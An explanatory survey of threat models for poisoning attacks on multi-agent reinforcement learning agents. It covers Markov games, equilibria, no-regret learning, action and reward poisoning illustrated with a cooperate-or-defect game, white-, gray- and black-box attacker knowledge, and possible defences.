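# Threat models for attackers who manipulate learning agents in multi-agent games: what the attacker knows, and how attack loss and cost are measured

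## Markov games, equilibria and no-regret learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that earned high rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in a shared environment, so the best action for one depends on what the others do. Common examples are self-driving cars, traffic signals and teams of robots. An outsider who can alter the signals passing between the agents and the environment can steer what the agents learn. A threat model specifies what this attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and what counts as success. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) defines such threat models for agents that learn while they play. Its definitions build on a model of games and a few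 notions of equilibrium that do not involve an attacker.

### The game

The model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has $m$ agents, $S$ states (the situations the environment can be in) and $A_i$ actions for each agent $i$. Liu and Lai use the tabular episodic version. "Tabular" means that the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. "Episodic" means that play is divided into $K$ separate episodes of $H$ steps each, for a total of $T = KH$ steps.

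At each step $h$, every agent sees the current state $s_h$, and all agents choose their actions simultaneously, forming the joint action $\mathbf{a}_h = (a_{1,h}, \dots, a_{m,h})$. The environment then gives each agent $i$ a random reward between 0 and 1, with mean $R_{i,h}(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)$, and draws the next state from the distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)$. The episode ends after step $H$, and a new one starts in a newly drawn random state.

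Because the reward depends on the joint action, an agent that takes the same action in the same state twice can earn different rewards if another agent acts differently. The agents form a team if their reward functions are identical, and a two-agent game is zero-sum if one agent's reward is always the negative of the other's. General-sum games place no restriction on the reward functions. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ten agents with ten actions each have $10^{10}$ of them. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem the curse of multiagents.

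Liu and Lai use a game that illustrates most of what follows. It has one state, one step and two agents, each of which can cooperate or defect. The table gives the mean rewards of agent 1 and agent 2.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The action names come from the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns an agent more, but in this game defecting always lowers both agents' rewards. Liu and Lai's attacker wants both agents to defect, which gives each of them the lowest reward in the table.

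### Policies, values and best responses

A policy $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step, and $\pi_{i,h}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. If the agents randomise independently, their policies form a product policy $\pi = \pi_1 \times \dots \times \pi_m$, and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the policies of all agents except $i$.

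The value function is the total reward agent $i$ can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$, when everyone follows $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{i,h'} \,\middle|\, s_h = s, \pi\right].$$

The Q-function $Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the same expectation with the joint action at step $h$ fixed to $\mathbf{a}$ and all agents following $\pi$ afterwards. It equals the mean reward $R_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a})$ plus the expected value of the next state. The two-agent example has no next state, so its Q-function is the reward table. Values still depend on the policy. For example, if both agents choose their actions by tossing fair coins, each has a value of 0.525, the average of its rewards in the four cells.

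When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and a policy that earns the most in it is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. The value of a best response is $V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,h}(s)$, and some deterministic policy always attains it. In the example, cooperation is the best response whatever the other agent does. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0.5. If the other agent defects, cooperating earns 0.5 and defecting earns 0.1.

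### Three notions of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. In symbols, for every initial state $s$,

$$\max_{i}\left(V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}(s) - V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s)\right) = 0.$$

An $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium allows a gap of up to $\epsilon$. The example has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both agents cooperate. Both defecting is far from an equilibrium, since either agent could raise its reward from 0.1 to 0.5 by switching, a gap of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

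In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently, but weaker equilibrium notions let them coordinate through a common random signal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each driver only their own action. Both swerve with probability 1/2, and each driver swerves alone with probability 1/4. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A driver told to swerve knows the other will also swerve with probability 2/3, and earns 14/3 on average either way. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and their rewards add up to 10.5 on average, compared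 with 9.33 in the best Nash equilibrium.

Such a scheme is a correlated equilibrium. Formally, it is a joint policy, possibly correlated, in which no agent gains from a strategy modification, a rule that maps the history and the agent's own recommended action to a substitute action. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) satisfies a weaker condition, that no agent gains by abandoning the scheme before hearing any recommendation. Its formula is therefore the Nash formula above without the requirement that agents randomise independently. Both have $\epsilon$-approximate versions, defined as for Nash.

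Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a correlated equilibrium and a CCE. Suppose the mediator always tells both players to choose the same sign, each sign a third of the time. Both players earn 0, and a player who instead commits in advance to any one sign also earns 0 on average, so this is a CCE. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will play rock and could win with paper, so it is not a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE.

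In the cooperate-or-defect game, all three sets contain only mutual cooperation, because an agent that defects with probability $p$ earns at least $0.4p$ less than it would by always cooperating, however the two agents' moves are correlated. For the same reason, each agent defects with probability at most $2.5\epsilon$ in an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE.

### Regret and the no-regret learner

Learning agents do not start at an equilibrium, so theorists need a way to score them on the way there. The usual score is best-in-hindsight regret. Replay all $K$ episodes with the other agents' policies exactly as they were, find the single fixed policy that would have earned agent $i$ the most, and subtract what agent $i$'s actual policies were worth:

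$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(K,H) = \max_{\pi'_i} \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V^{\pi'_i \times \pi^k_{-i}}_{i,1}(s^k_1) - V^{\pi^k}_{i,1}(s^k_1)\right].$$

Here $\pi^k$ is the joint policy in episode $k$ and $s^k_1$ is that episode's initial state. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives a simple example. An opponent plays rock for the first half of $K$ games of rock-paper-scissors and paper for the second half. Always playing paper would have won the first half and tied the second, for a total of $K/2$. The equilibrium strategy, which picks all three signs at random with equal probability, averages zero, so its regret is $K/2$. Equilibrium play is safe, but it can win much less than is possible against an opponent who plays badly.

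Regret compares the agent's play with another policy while holding the other players' actions fixed. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) points out that if the agent had really played the other policy, the others would have seen different results and reacted. Regret therefore does not measure what would actually have happened.

A no-regret learner is an agent whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$. Its regret is $o(T)$, meaning that the ratio of regret to $T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, though the regret itself may grow without limit. Ma and colleagues write the condition as expected regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, and note that EXP3.P, a standard algorithm for repeated choice among fixed options, achieves $\alpha = 1/2$.

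| Total steps $T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | Share of steps | $T^{2/3}$ | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 464 | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 215,443 | 0.2% |

A quantity that is always a tenth of $T$ is not $o(T)$, because its share of $T$ never falls. The notation also hides constants, which can matter in a finite experiment. For example, $500\sqrt{T}$ is $o(T)$, but at a million steps it is still half of $T$.

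When one action is always better by at least a fixed margin, an agent's regret limits how often it can choose another action. In the two-agent example, each defection lowers the defector's reward by at least 0.4, so an agent that defects $N$ times has regret of at least $0.4N$. If its regret after a million rounds is 1,000, it has defected at most 2,500 times, or in 0.25% of the rounds. This bound holds however the agent learns. An attacker who wants defection would want it to be the better action by a fixed margin, so that the same bound limits cooperation instead.

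### What learning reaches

Suppose agents repeatedly play a one-step game and each agent's regret, divided by the number of rounds, is at most $\epsilon$. Then no agent could have gained more than $\epsilon$ per round by always playing one fixed action, so the empirical distribution of their joint actions is an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE. To reach correlated equilibria, the agents need low swap regret, a stricter measure that also counts what an agent would have gained by following a rule such as "whenever I was about to play rock, play paper".

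The guarantee covers the average of past play and may not hold for the players' current policies. Garrido-Merchán runs multiplicative weights, a textbook no-regret rule, against itself at rock-paper-scissors. The players' average play converges to the equilibrium, but their current policies move away from it. Over 2,000 steps, the current policies' distance from the equilibrium, measured as a sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, rises from 0.036 to 1.202.

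The average play of no-regret learners is not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium in general, with two-player zero-sum games the main exception. In general-sum games, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with a single state and a single step, as Jin and colleagues note. No efficient algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists. CCEs are far easier to find. In a one-step game, they are defined by linear inequalities in the probabilities of the joint actions, so standard linear programming can find one. Agents that learn only from their own rewards also lack information about the other agents' rewards. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2003 theorem of Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no smooth, memoryless learning rule of this kind converges to Nash in every game. The theorem does not rule out learning altogether, because rules that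 remember two rounds and randomise escape part of it.

CCEs can be harder to compute in games with several steps. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that even approximate CCEs are PPAD-hard to find in games of unlimited length if the policy has to be stationary, that is, the same at every step. This holds even for two players who take turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness to games in which only one of the two players influences the next state. The difficulty goes away once the policy may depend on the step number. One can then solve the last step as a one-step game, use the resulting values to solve the step before it, and work back to the start. Liu and Lai's agents have step-dependent policies and a fixed horizon $H$, so these hardness results don't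 apply to them.

Liu, Wang and Jin showed that if an agent sees its opponents' actions but not their policies, its regret against the best fixed policy over $K$ episodes of length $H$ can be of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}$. Their proof uses an opponent with memory to simulate an environment with hidden states, which is already known to be exponentially hard to learn. With $H = 20$, $2^H$ is just over a million, so regret may grow linearly in $K$ for the first million episodes. This matters because several attack results assume that every agent has sublinear regret in any Markov game. Standard algorithms meet that assumption in one-step games, but it is a strong assumption when episodes are long and opponents are hostile.

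In their experiments, Liu and Lai attack V-learning, an algorithm from Jin and colleagues. It is decentralised, since each agent runs its own copy and needs only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. Each agent keeps one value estimate per state and step, whereas Q-learning would need one for every joint action at each state and step. A bandit algorithm, which learns from payoffs alone which of several options is best, chooses the action at each state and step. In general-sum games, V-learning finds an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE in on the order of $H^5 S A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $A$ is the largest number of actions any single agent has, and adding agents barely changes this number. The guarantee applies to a policy that the agents assemble after training, and they must share a random seed to carry it out. In the cooperate-or-defect game, V-learning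 reduces to one bandit algorithm per agent, and without an attack both agents settle on cooperation.

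## The attacker between agents and environment

Without interference, learning agents in the cooperate-or-defect game settle on cooperation because it earns higher rewards. An attacker who wants them to defect has to change what they experience. Liu and Lai place this attacker between the agents and the environment, where actions travel one way and rewards and states travel back. Each step $h$ of an episode runs as follows.

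1. The agents see the state $s_h$ and choose the joint action $\mathbf{a}_h$.
2. The attacker sees the state and the joint action, and may replace any agent's action $a_{i,h}$ with another action $\tilde a_{i,h}$ that this agent could have chosen.
3. The environment receives the resulting joint action $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_h$. It draws each agent's reward $r_{i,h}$ with mean $R_{i,h}(s_h, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}_h)$, and the next state from $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}_h)$.
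4. The attacker sees the rewards and may change $r_{i,h}$ to $\tilde r_{i,h}$.
5. Agent $i$ receives $\tilde r_{i,h}$ and the next state, and learns from them as if they had followed from $\mathbf{a}_h$, the joint action the agents chose.

The attack relies on the mismatch in step 5. If an agent cooperates but the environment receives "defect", the agent will attribute the resulting low reward to cooperating.

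The attacker observes every state, action and reward, but cannot alter the transition rule $P_h$ or the reward function, and has no access to the agents' code or stored value estimates. The next state reaches the agents unaltered, so the attacker can influence it only by choosing which of the existing actions the environment receives. White-box, gray-box and black-box threat models differ in what the attacker knows about the game in advance, but all use the same protocol.

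### Changing actions, rewards or both

An action poisoning attack changes only actions, a reward poisoning attack changes only rewards, and a mixed attack changes both. Researchers developed these attacks one at a time, in settings with a single learner.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, put an attacker between an environment and one agent running Q-learning. The attacker could add a perturbation $\delta_t$ to each reward, up to a maximum size $\Delta$. It had more access than Liu and Lai's attacker, and could read the agent's table of value estimates at every step. If the attacker cares about the agent's behaviour in only a few states, and $\Delta$ is large enough, an attack that uses the table can make the agent learn the target policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states. Attacks that use only the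 current state, action and next state can take exponentially many steps.

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) introduced this kind of action poisoning. In one of its examples, an attacker tampers with a self-driving car's action signal and so changes the braking force. The black-box attacker only has to hijack the communication link, without breaking into the agent or the environment. This gives the attacker less control. If the target policy is already the worst one available, the attacker cannot make it look best without also tampering with actions when the agent follows that policy.

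Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two and called this a man-in-the-middle attack. They mention drones that patrol conservation areas, where poachers could falsify both the drones' actions and the feedback on them. Liu and Lai's 2023 protocol is the same, but with $m$ agents instead of one. The added difficulty is that replacing one agent's action changes everyone's rewards.

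*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) still uses these categories, sorting attacks on standard reinforcement learning into reward, action and environment poisoning, and lists Liu and Lai's attack among the multi-agent ones. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a finer division, with four points in each step where an attacker can interfere: the environment's state, the agent's observation of it, the action and the reward. Liu and Lai's attacker controls the last two.

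### The post-attack game

Suppose the attacker uses a Markov attack strategy, a rule that depends only on the current step, state and actions and stays the same across episodes. Let $\mathcal{A}_h(\mathbf{a}' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ be the probability that the environment receives $\mathbf{a}'$ when the agents chose $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. From the agents' side, the next state then follows the rule

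$$\tilde P_h(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \mathcal{A}_h(\mathbf{a}' \mid s, \mathbf{a})\, P_h(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}').$$

If the attacker changes only actions, the mean rewards average in the same way. If it also changes rewards, those changes are added to the average. In both cases, the agents face new mean rewards $\tilde R_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a})$ that depend only on the step, the state and the joint action. The attacker and the environment together are therefore equivalent to another Markov game, called the post-attack game, with the same states, actions and number of steps. The agents' experience is the same as if they were playing the post-attack game with no attacker.

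If an algorithm is guaranteed sublinear regret in every Markov game, that guarantee also covers the post-attack game. The attacker therefore only has to design a game in which the target policy is best by a fixed margin, and the guarantee then ensures that the learners play that policy almost all the time in the long run.

In the cooperate-or-defect game, an attacker who wants mutual defection could use any of three rules:

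- **Swap** (action poisoning): send the environment the opposite of what each agent chose.
- **Zero** (reward poisoning): set the reward of any agent that cooperated to 0.
- **Replace and zero** (mixed attack): turn every "cooperate" into "defect", and set the reward of any agent that chose to cooperate to 0.

The table gives the mean rewards of agent 1 and agent 2 for each pair of chosen actions.

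| Agents choose | No attack | Swap | Zero | Replace and zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only agent 1 cooperates | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.1 |
| Only agent 2 cooperates | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
| Both defect | 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Under all three rules, defecting gives an agent a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. The margin is at least 0.4 under the swap and at least 0.1 under the other two, so the regret bound that limited defection in the original game now limits cooperation. An agent with regret of 1,000 after a million rounds has cooperated at most 2,500 times under the swap and at most 10,000 times under the others.

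The swap has the largest margin but is a poor attack for two reasons. Once the agents have learned to defect, the attacker has to keep changing both defections into cooperation indefinitely. The environment also receives mutual cooperation, so the agents earn 1 each. Liu and Lai considered the single-agent version of this swap in 2021 and set it aside for both reasons. The other two rules do not change mutual defection, so the attacker interferes less and less as the agents learn, and the agents end up with the true reward of 0.1.

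The argument relies on the attack rule staying fixed. If the rule changes between episodes, the agents no longer face a single game, and guarantees proved for a fixed game no longer apply. Some one-step learners, such as EXP3.P, still have guarantees because theirs hold even when payoffs change every round. Because their attacker adapts to the agent, Zhang and colleagues could not use the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning. They proved instead that the agent's value estimates eventually stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true optimal values, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step.

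### Keeping rewards in range

Liu and Lai require the mean rewards after the attack to lie between 0 and 1, as the original rewards do. Without this limit, reward poisoning alone would always work, because the attacker could set the reward for every non-target action to $-H$. An agent that deviates at step $h$ would then get $-H$ at that step and at most 1 in each of the $H-h$ remaining steps, for a total of at most $-h$. Following the target policy would give at least 0, so deviating would be worse in any original game.

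Such an attack is easy to detect. An agent that knows rewards lie between 0 and 1 can tell that something is wrong from a single reward of $-2$. Ma and colleagues make the same point about games with few possible outcomes. Rock-paper-scissors naturally ends only in a win, a tie or a loss, so a payoff of 0.37 would arouse suspicion, and an attacker should use only the payoffs for those three results.

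Bounded rewards can also make an attack impossible. For a single learner, Rangi and colleagues show that reward poisoning alone is enough to install the target policy when rewards are unbounded, with a total change of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. With bounded rewards, they construct environments where neither reward poisoning nor action poisoning can install the target policy if the attacker leaves the target actions alone. In the running example, mutual defection has a true reward of 0.1, and the attacker can lower the reward for cooperating to 0 but no further, which leaves a margin of 0.1. If the true reward for mutual defection were 0, an attacker who left it unchanged could at best produce a tie. Liu and Lai rule this case out by assuming that the target policy's mean rewards are positive for every agent.

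Other limits on rewards are possible. Zhang and colleagues cap the size of each change and prove that below a threshold the agent eventually learns the truly optimal policy despite the attack. The threshold is

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\, g_{\min},$$

where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest gap, over all states, between the true long-run value of the best action and that of the runner-up. With a gap of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent is safe if no single reward changes by 0.05 or more.

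Agents that generalise across actions can constrain the attacker in another way. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a single agent that models rewards as a linear function of features. Because actions share features, the attacker cannot always make one action look bad without affecting the others. The paper gives an optimisation problem whose solution determines whether an attacker can install a given policy at sublinear cost. In some environments this is impossible, even against a standard algorithm with no defences.

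### Five other attackers

The designer in Ma and colleagues' work changes the payoff table of a one-step game before each round, for instance through taxes or subsidies. Each player sees only their own payoff for the actions played, not the whole table. The designer must set every payoff in the table before the players move, whereas the man in the middle sees the joint action first and changes only the rewards the agents are about to receive. If the man in the middle follows a reward rule fixed in advance, the two attacks are equivalent in a one-step game.

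In offline learning, agents learn from a stored dataset, and an attacker can edit it before they see it. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who changes the rewards in the dataset. This attacker has all the data at once, so they can estimate the game from it and plan every change together. Zhang and colleagues consider this the easier problem. But if some joint action never appears in the dataset at some state and step, there are some learners the attacker cannot steer.

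*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who alters the environment's rewards or transition rule. In inventory management, for example, the attacker could manipulate supply and demand. An attacker who only replaces actions has less power. In the cooperate-or-defect game, no choice of replacements can push an agent's mean reward below 0.1 or above 1, because the environment still applies its own reward table.

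An attacker can also be one of the players. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained an opponent against a simulated humanoid robot with a fixed policy. In a game where the robot had to run past a blocker, the adversarial blocker won 86% of episodes without ever standing up, against 47% for a normal one. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the robot, the robot won 99%. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker control a peer while the victim is still learning. In one example, the victim earns 1 for matching the peer's choice between two actions, 0 for a mismatch, and $r$ for doing nothing. However the peer randomises, one of the two actions matches at least half the time, so the attacker cannot make doing nothing best unless $r$ is above 0.5. An attacker who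 sets the victim's rewards directly does not face this limit.

Finally, an attacker can perturb the observations a trained policy receives. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, altered the images given to policies trained to play Atari games. In many cases, changes too small to survive conversion to 8-bit images cut the score by half or more. The damage stops when the perturbation does because the policy is unchanged, unlike when a man in the middle interferes during learning.

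### If agents suspect, channels close or algorithms change

Liu and Lai assume that the agents do not know the attacker exists. They argue that a fixed attack rule is hard to detect because the post-attack game is also an ordinary Markov game, and agents with no prior information have nothing to compare it with. Their black-box attack is easier to notice because its rule changes partway through, which changes the transition probabilities.

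However, agents often do have prior information. In the cooperate-or-defect game, the two agents always have the same mean reward. Under the two rules that zero rewards, an agent that cooperates alone earns less than its partner, so a team that knew its rewards should match could detect the attack by comparing them. This comparison would not reveal the swap, but a robot that measures its own movements could detect it, because it can tell that it did not do what it chose to do. The protocol gives agents no such measurement.

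McMahan and colleagues study a victim that knows about the attacker and picks the policy that does best under the worst attack. Finding such a defence is NP-hard in general, even approximately, if the attacker can alter observations. If the attacker can't, optimal Markov defences can be computed in polynomial time in many cases. Liu and Lai's attacker changes only actions and rewards, which is the easier case, but McMahan and colleagues analyse a single victim, not a group of learners.

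The protocol also gives the attacker access to every agent's channel, and closing one can be enough to stop the attack. Suppose the attacker can reach only agent 1 in the cooperate-or-defect game. It can still teach agent 1 to defect by zeroing its reward for cooperating. But agent 2 now receives its true rewards, which the attacker can influence only through the action sent on agent 1's behalf. Agent 2 gets at least 0.5 by cooperating and at most 0.5 by defecting, so the attacker can never make it strictly prefer defection.

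An attacker may also have only intermittent access. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) models an attacker who corrupts rewards in only a fraction of time steps to lower the agent's return. If the attacker in the cooperate-or-defect game can set cooperators' rewards to zero only in a random fraction $q$ of rounds, cooperating against a defector yields $0.5(1-q)$ on average and defecting yields 0.1, so defecting is better only if $q$ is above 0.8.

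Full access is more realistic in some applications than in others. In a recommender system the rewards may be users' clicks, so anyone who can pose as many users can poison the rewards without breaking into anything. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the example of training on an untrusted simulator, where whoever runs the simulator controls the rewards.

The last assumption is that the agents keep the learning algorithm they started with. A group that suspected an attack could switch to one designed to withstand corruption. Rangi and colleagues cite one for single agents, BARBAR-RL, whose regret in the true environment is of order $\sqrt{T} + C^2$, where $C$ is the total amount of corruption. If $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, this regret is sublinear and the attack fails. Liu and Lai's 2021 attack on UCB-H, a standard Q-learning algorithm, needs only a logarithmic number of changed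 actions. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, an attacker would need about 14 changes against UCB-H and about 1,000 against BARBAR-RL, which is still a small share of the steps.

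## What white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers know

Liu and Lai's white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers watch the same signals and differ only in what they know before the first episode begins.

The white-box attacker knows the game, meaning the transition probabilities $P_h$ and the mean rewards $R_{i,h}$ for every step, state and joint action. The gray-box attacker knows neither the game nor the agents' algorithms, but it knows the target policy $\pi^\dagger$. The black-box attacker does not know the target policy either. It has only a goal, expressed as its own reward function $R_\dagger$, and must find out which policy serves that goal.

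| | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game | Knows all of it | Knows none of it | Knows none of it |
| Target policy $\pi^\dagger$ | Has it, or computes it from $R_\dagger$ | Has it from the start | Has to search for one |
| Attacker's reward function $R_\dagger$ | Needs it only if it has no target policy | Can do without it | Has it from the start |
| Can count departures from $\pi^\dagger$ | Yes | Yes | No |
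| Can measure its shortfall under $R_\dagger$ | If it has $R_\dagger$ | If it has $R_\dagger$ | Yes |

The black-box attacker still needs to know the number of states, joint actions and steps per episode, because its exploration rule uses them to work out how far to trust its estimates. Liu and Lai also base the length of the exploration on the total number of episodes, so the attacker needs some idea of how long the agents will go on learning.

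The black-box attacker knows $R_\dagger$ only through samples. After each step, it receives a reward $r_\dagger$ for the joint action the environment has just carried out, and it estimates the function from these rewards. For many goals, it can compute $r_\dagger$ from the rewards it intercepts. For example, an attacker that wants to hurt agent 1 can use $1 - r_1$.

### Turning a goal into a target policy

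An attacker with a reward function wants the joint policy that collects the most of it. Since $R_\dagger$ gives one number for each joint action, the attacker can treat the $m$ agents as a single player who picks the whole joint action, and the game becomes an ordinary one-player problem. Bellman's optimality equations solve it:

$$Q^*_{\dagger,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) = R_{\dagger,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\, V^*_{\dagger,h+1}(s'), \qquad V^*_{\dagger,h}(s) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q^*_{\dagger,h}(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

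Since $V^*_{\dagger,H+1}$ is zero, the attacker can solve the last step first and work back to the start. The best joint actions at each step form the target policy. A white-box attacker given a reward function instead of a target policy can therefore compute the target policy itself.

In the one-step cooperate-or-defect game, the attacker can choose which outcome to aim for from the reward table alone. If $R_\dagger$ is 1 minus agent 1's reward, mutual defection scores 0.9 and no other outcome scores more than 0.5. In longer games, the attacker also needs the transition probabilities. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, describe an attacker who wants to reduce an agent's total reward and sees that one of two actions gives a lower immediate reward, but that action leads to a state with a much higher reward later. Suppose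 it gives 0.2 now and 0.9 at the next step, while the other action gives 0.5 now and 0.1 next. An attacker who looks only at immediate rewards steers the agent to the first action, for a total of 1.1, while one who knows where the actions lead steers it to the second, for a total of 0.6.

Without $P_h$, neither a gray-box nor a black-box attacker can compute the right-hand side of the equation. The gray-box attacker doesn't need to, because it already knows the policy the equation would give. The black-box attacker has to estimate the missing terms from what it observes, so it finds only an approximately best policy. Sun and colleagues point out that the attacker must first learn what the worst behaviour is, which is as hard as the agent's own learning problem, and then lead the agent to it.

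### Five kinds of knowledge

Liu and Lai call an attack white-box, gray-box or black-box depending on whether the attacker knows the game and whether it has a target policy. Other authors focus more on what the attacker knows about the learner's algorithm, its internal state while it learns, and how fast its regret grows.

Liu and Lai define even their white-box attacker as knowing only the game. Their guarantees for white-box and gray-box attacks hold for any no-regret learner.

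At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows everything except future randomness. It reads the agent's value table and knows the environment and the agent's exact Q-learning settings, including the exploration probability and the learning-rate schedule.

In Ma and colleagues' work, the designer knows the original payoff table, the target actions and the exponent $\alpha$ in the players' regret bound $T^\alpha$, but not the players' algorithms. The designer uses $\alpha$ only when the target actions' payoffs lie at the edge of the allowed range. The designer then has to alter those payoffs by an amount that shrinks over time. In round $t$ the alteration has weight $t^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$ for some small positive $\epsilon$, so that the total incentive to play the target outgrows the players' regret. A designer who assumes $\alpha = 1/2$ and sets $\epsilon = 0.1$ builds up an incentive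 that grows like $T^{0.6}$. If the players' regret grows like $T^{0.75}$, it outgrows this incentive and the guarantee no longer holds.

The attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) knows less. It has a target policy, but it faces a sequence of learners without knowing the environment or their algorithms. It may assume that they are no-regret learners, but it doesn't know their regret rate.

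Attackers are even more limited in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace tables. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) study an attacker that knows only which states and actions exist. It has no target policy and aims only to make the agent end up performing badly. They also assume the attacker lacks the memory and computing power to learn from past observations, so it cannot use the explore-first approach of Liu and Lai's black-box attacker.

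The table classifies the main attackers by what they know beforehand or can read during the attack. A "no" in the last column means the attacker assumes the agents learn well in the long run but does not use a rate.

| Attacker and its authors' label | Game | Target policy | Algorithm | Internal state | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lai 2023, white-box | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
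| Liu and Lai 2023, gray-box | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liu and Lai 2023, black-box | No | No | No | No | No |
| Liu and Lai 2021, black-box | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rakhsha and colleagues 2021, black-box | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rangi and colleagues 2022, black-box | No | Yes | No | No | Assumes $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues 2026, black-box | Features only | Yes | General type | No | No |
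| Ma and colleagues 2021, no label | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues 2020, white-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Sun and colleagues 2020, white-box | No | Optional | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Sun and colleagues 2020, black-box | No | Optional | Disputed | No | Not needed |
| Xu and colleagues 2022, fully black-box | No | No | No | No | No |

### One label, several attackers

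Four attackers in this table are labeled "black-box" and have a "yes" under target policy. By Liu and Lai's 2023 definitions, all four are gray-box or close to it, including the one they called black-box in 2021. The match is especially close for Rangi and colleagues, whose black-box attack on a single learner is the rule that Liu and Lai's gray-box attacker applies to each of $m$ agents. Yet an appendix to the 2023 paper lists Rangi and colleagues' work among white-box attacks.

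The meaning of "white-box" also varies between papers. Liu and Lai's 2021 paper uses it for knowledge of the environment, the agent's algorithm, the agent's earlier policies, or all of these. Sun and colleagues call an attacker who knows both the environment and the learner "omniscient". Their white-box attacker knows the learner's algorithm and policy but not the environment, which is nearly the reverse of what Liu and Lai's 2023 attacker knows. Their black-box attacker knows neither the environment nor the learner's parameters. Xu and colleagues object that this black-box attack still requires the learner's update rule, so it would not work in what they consider a black-box setting.

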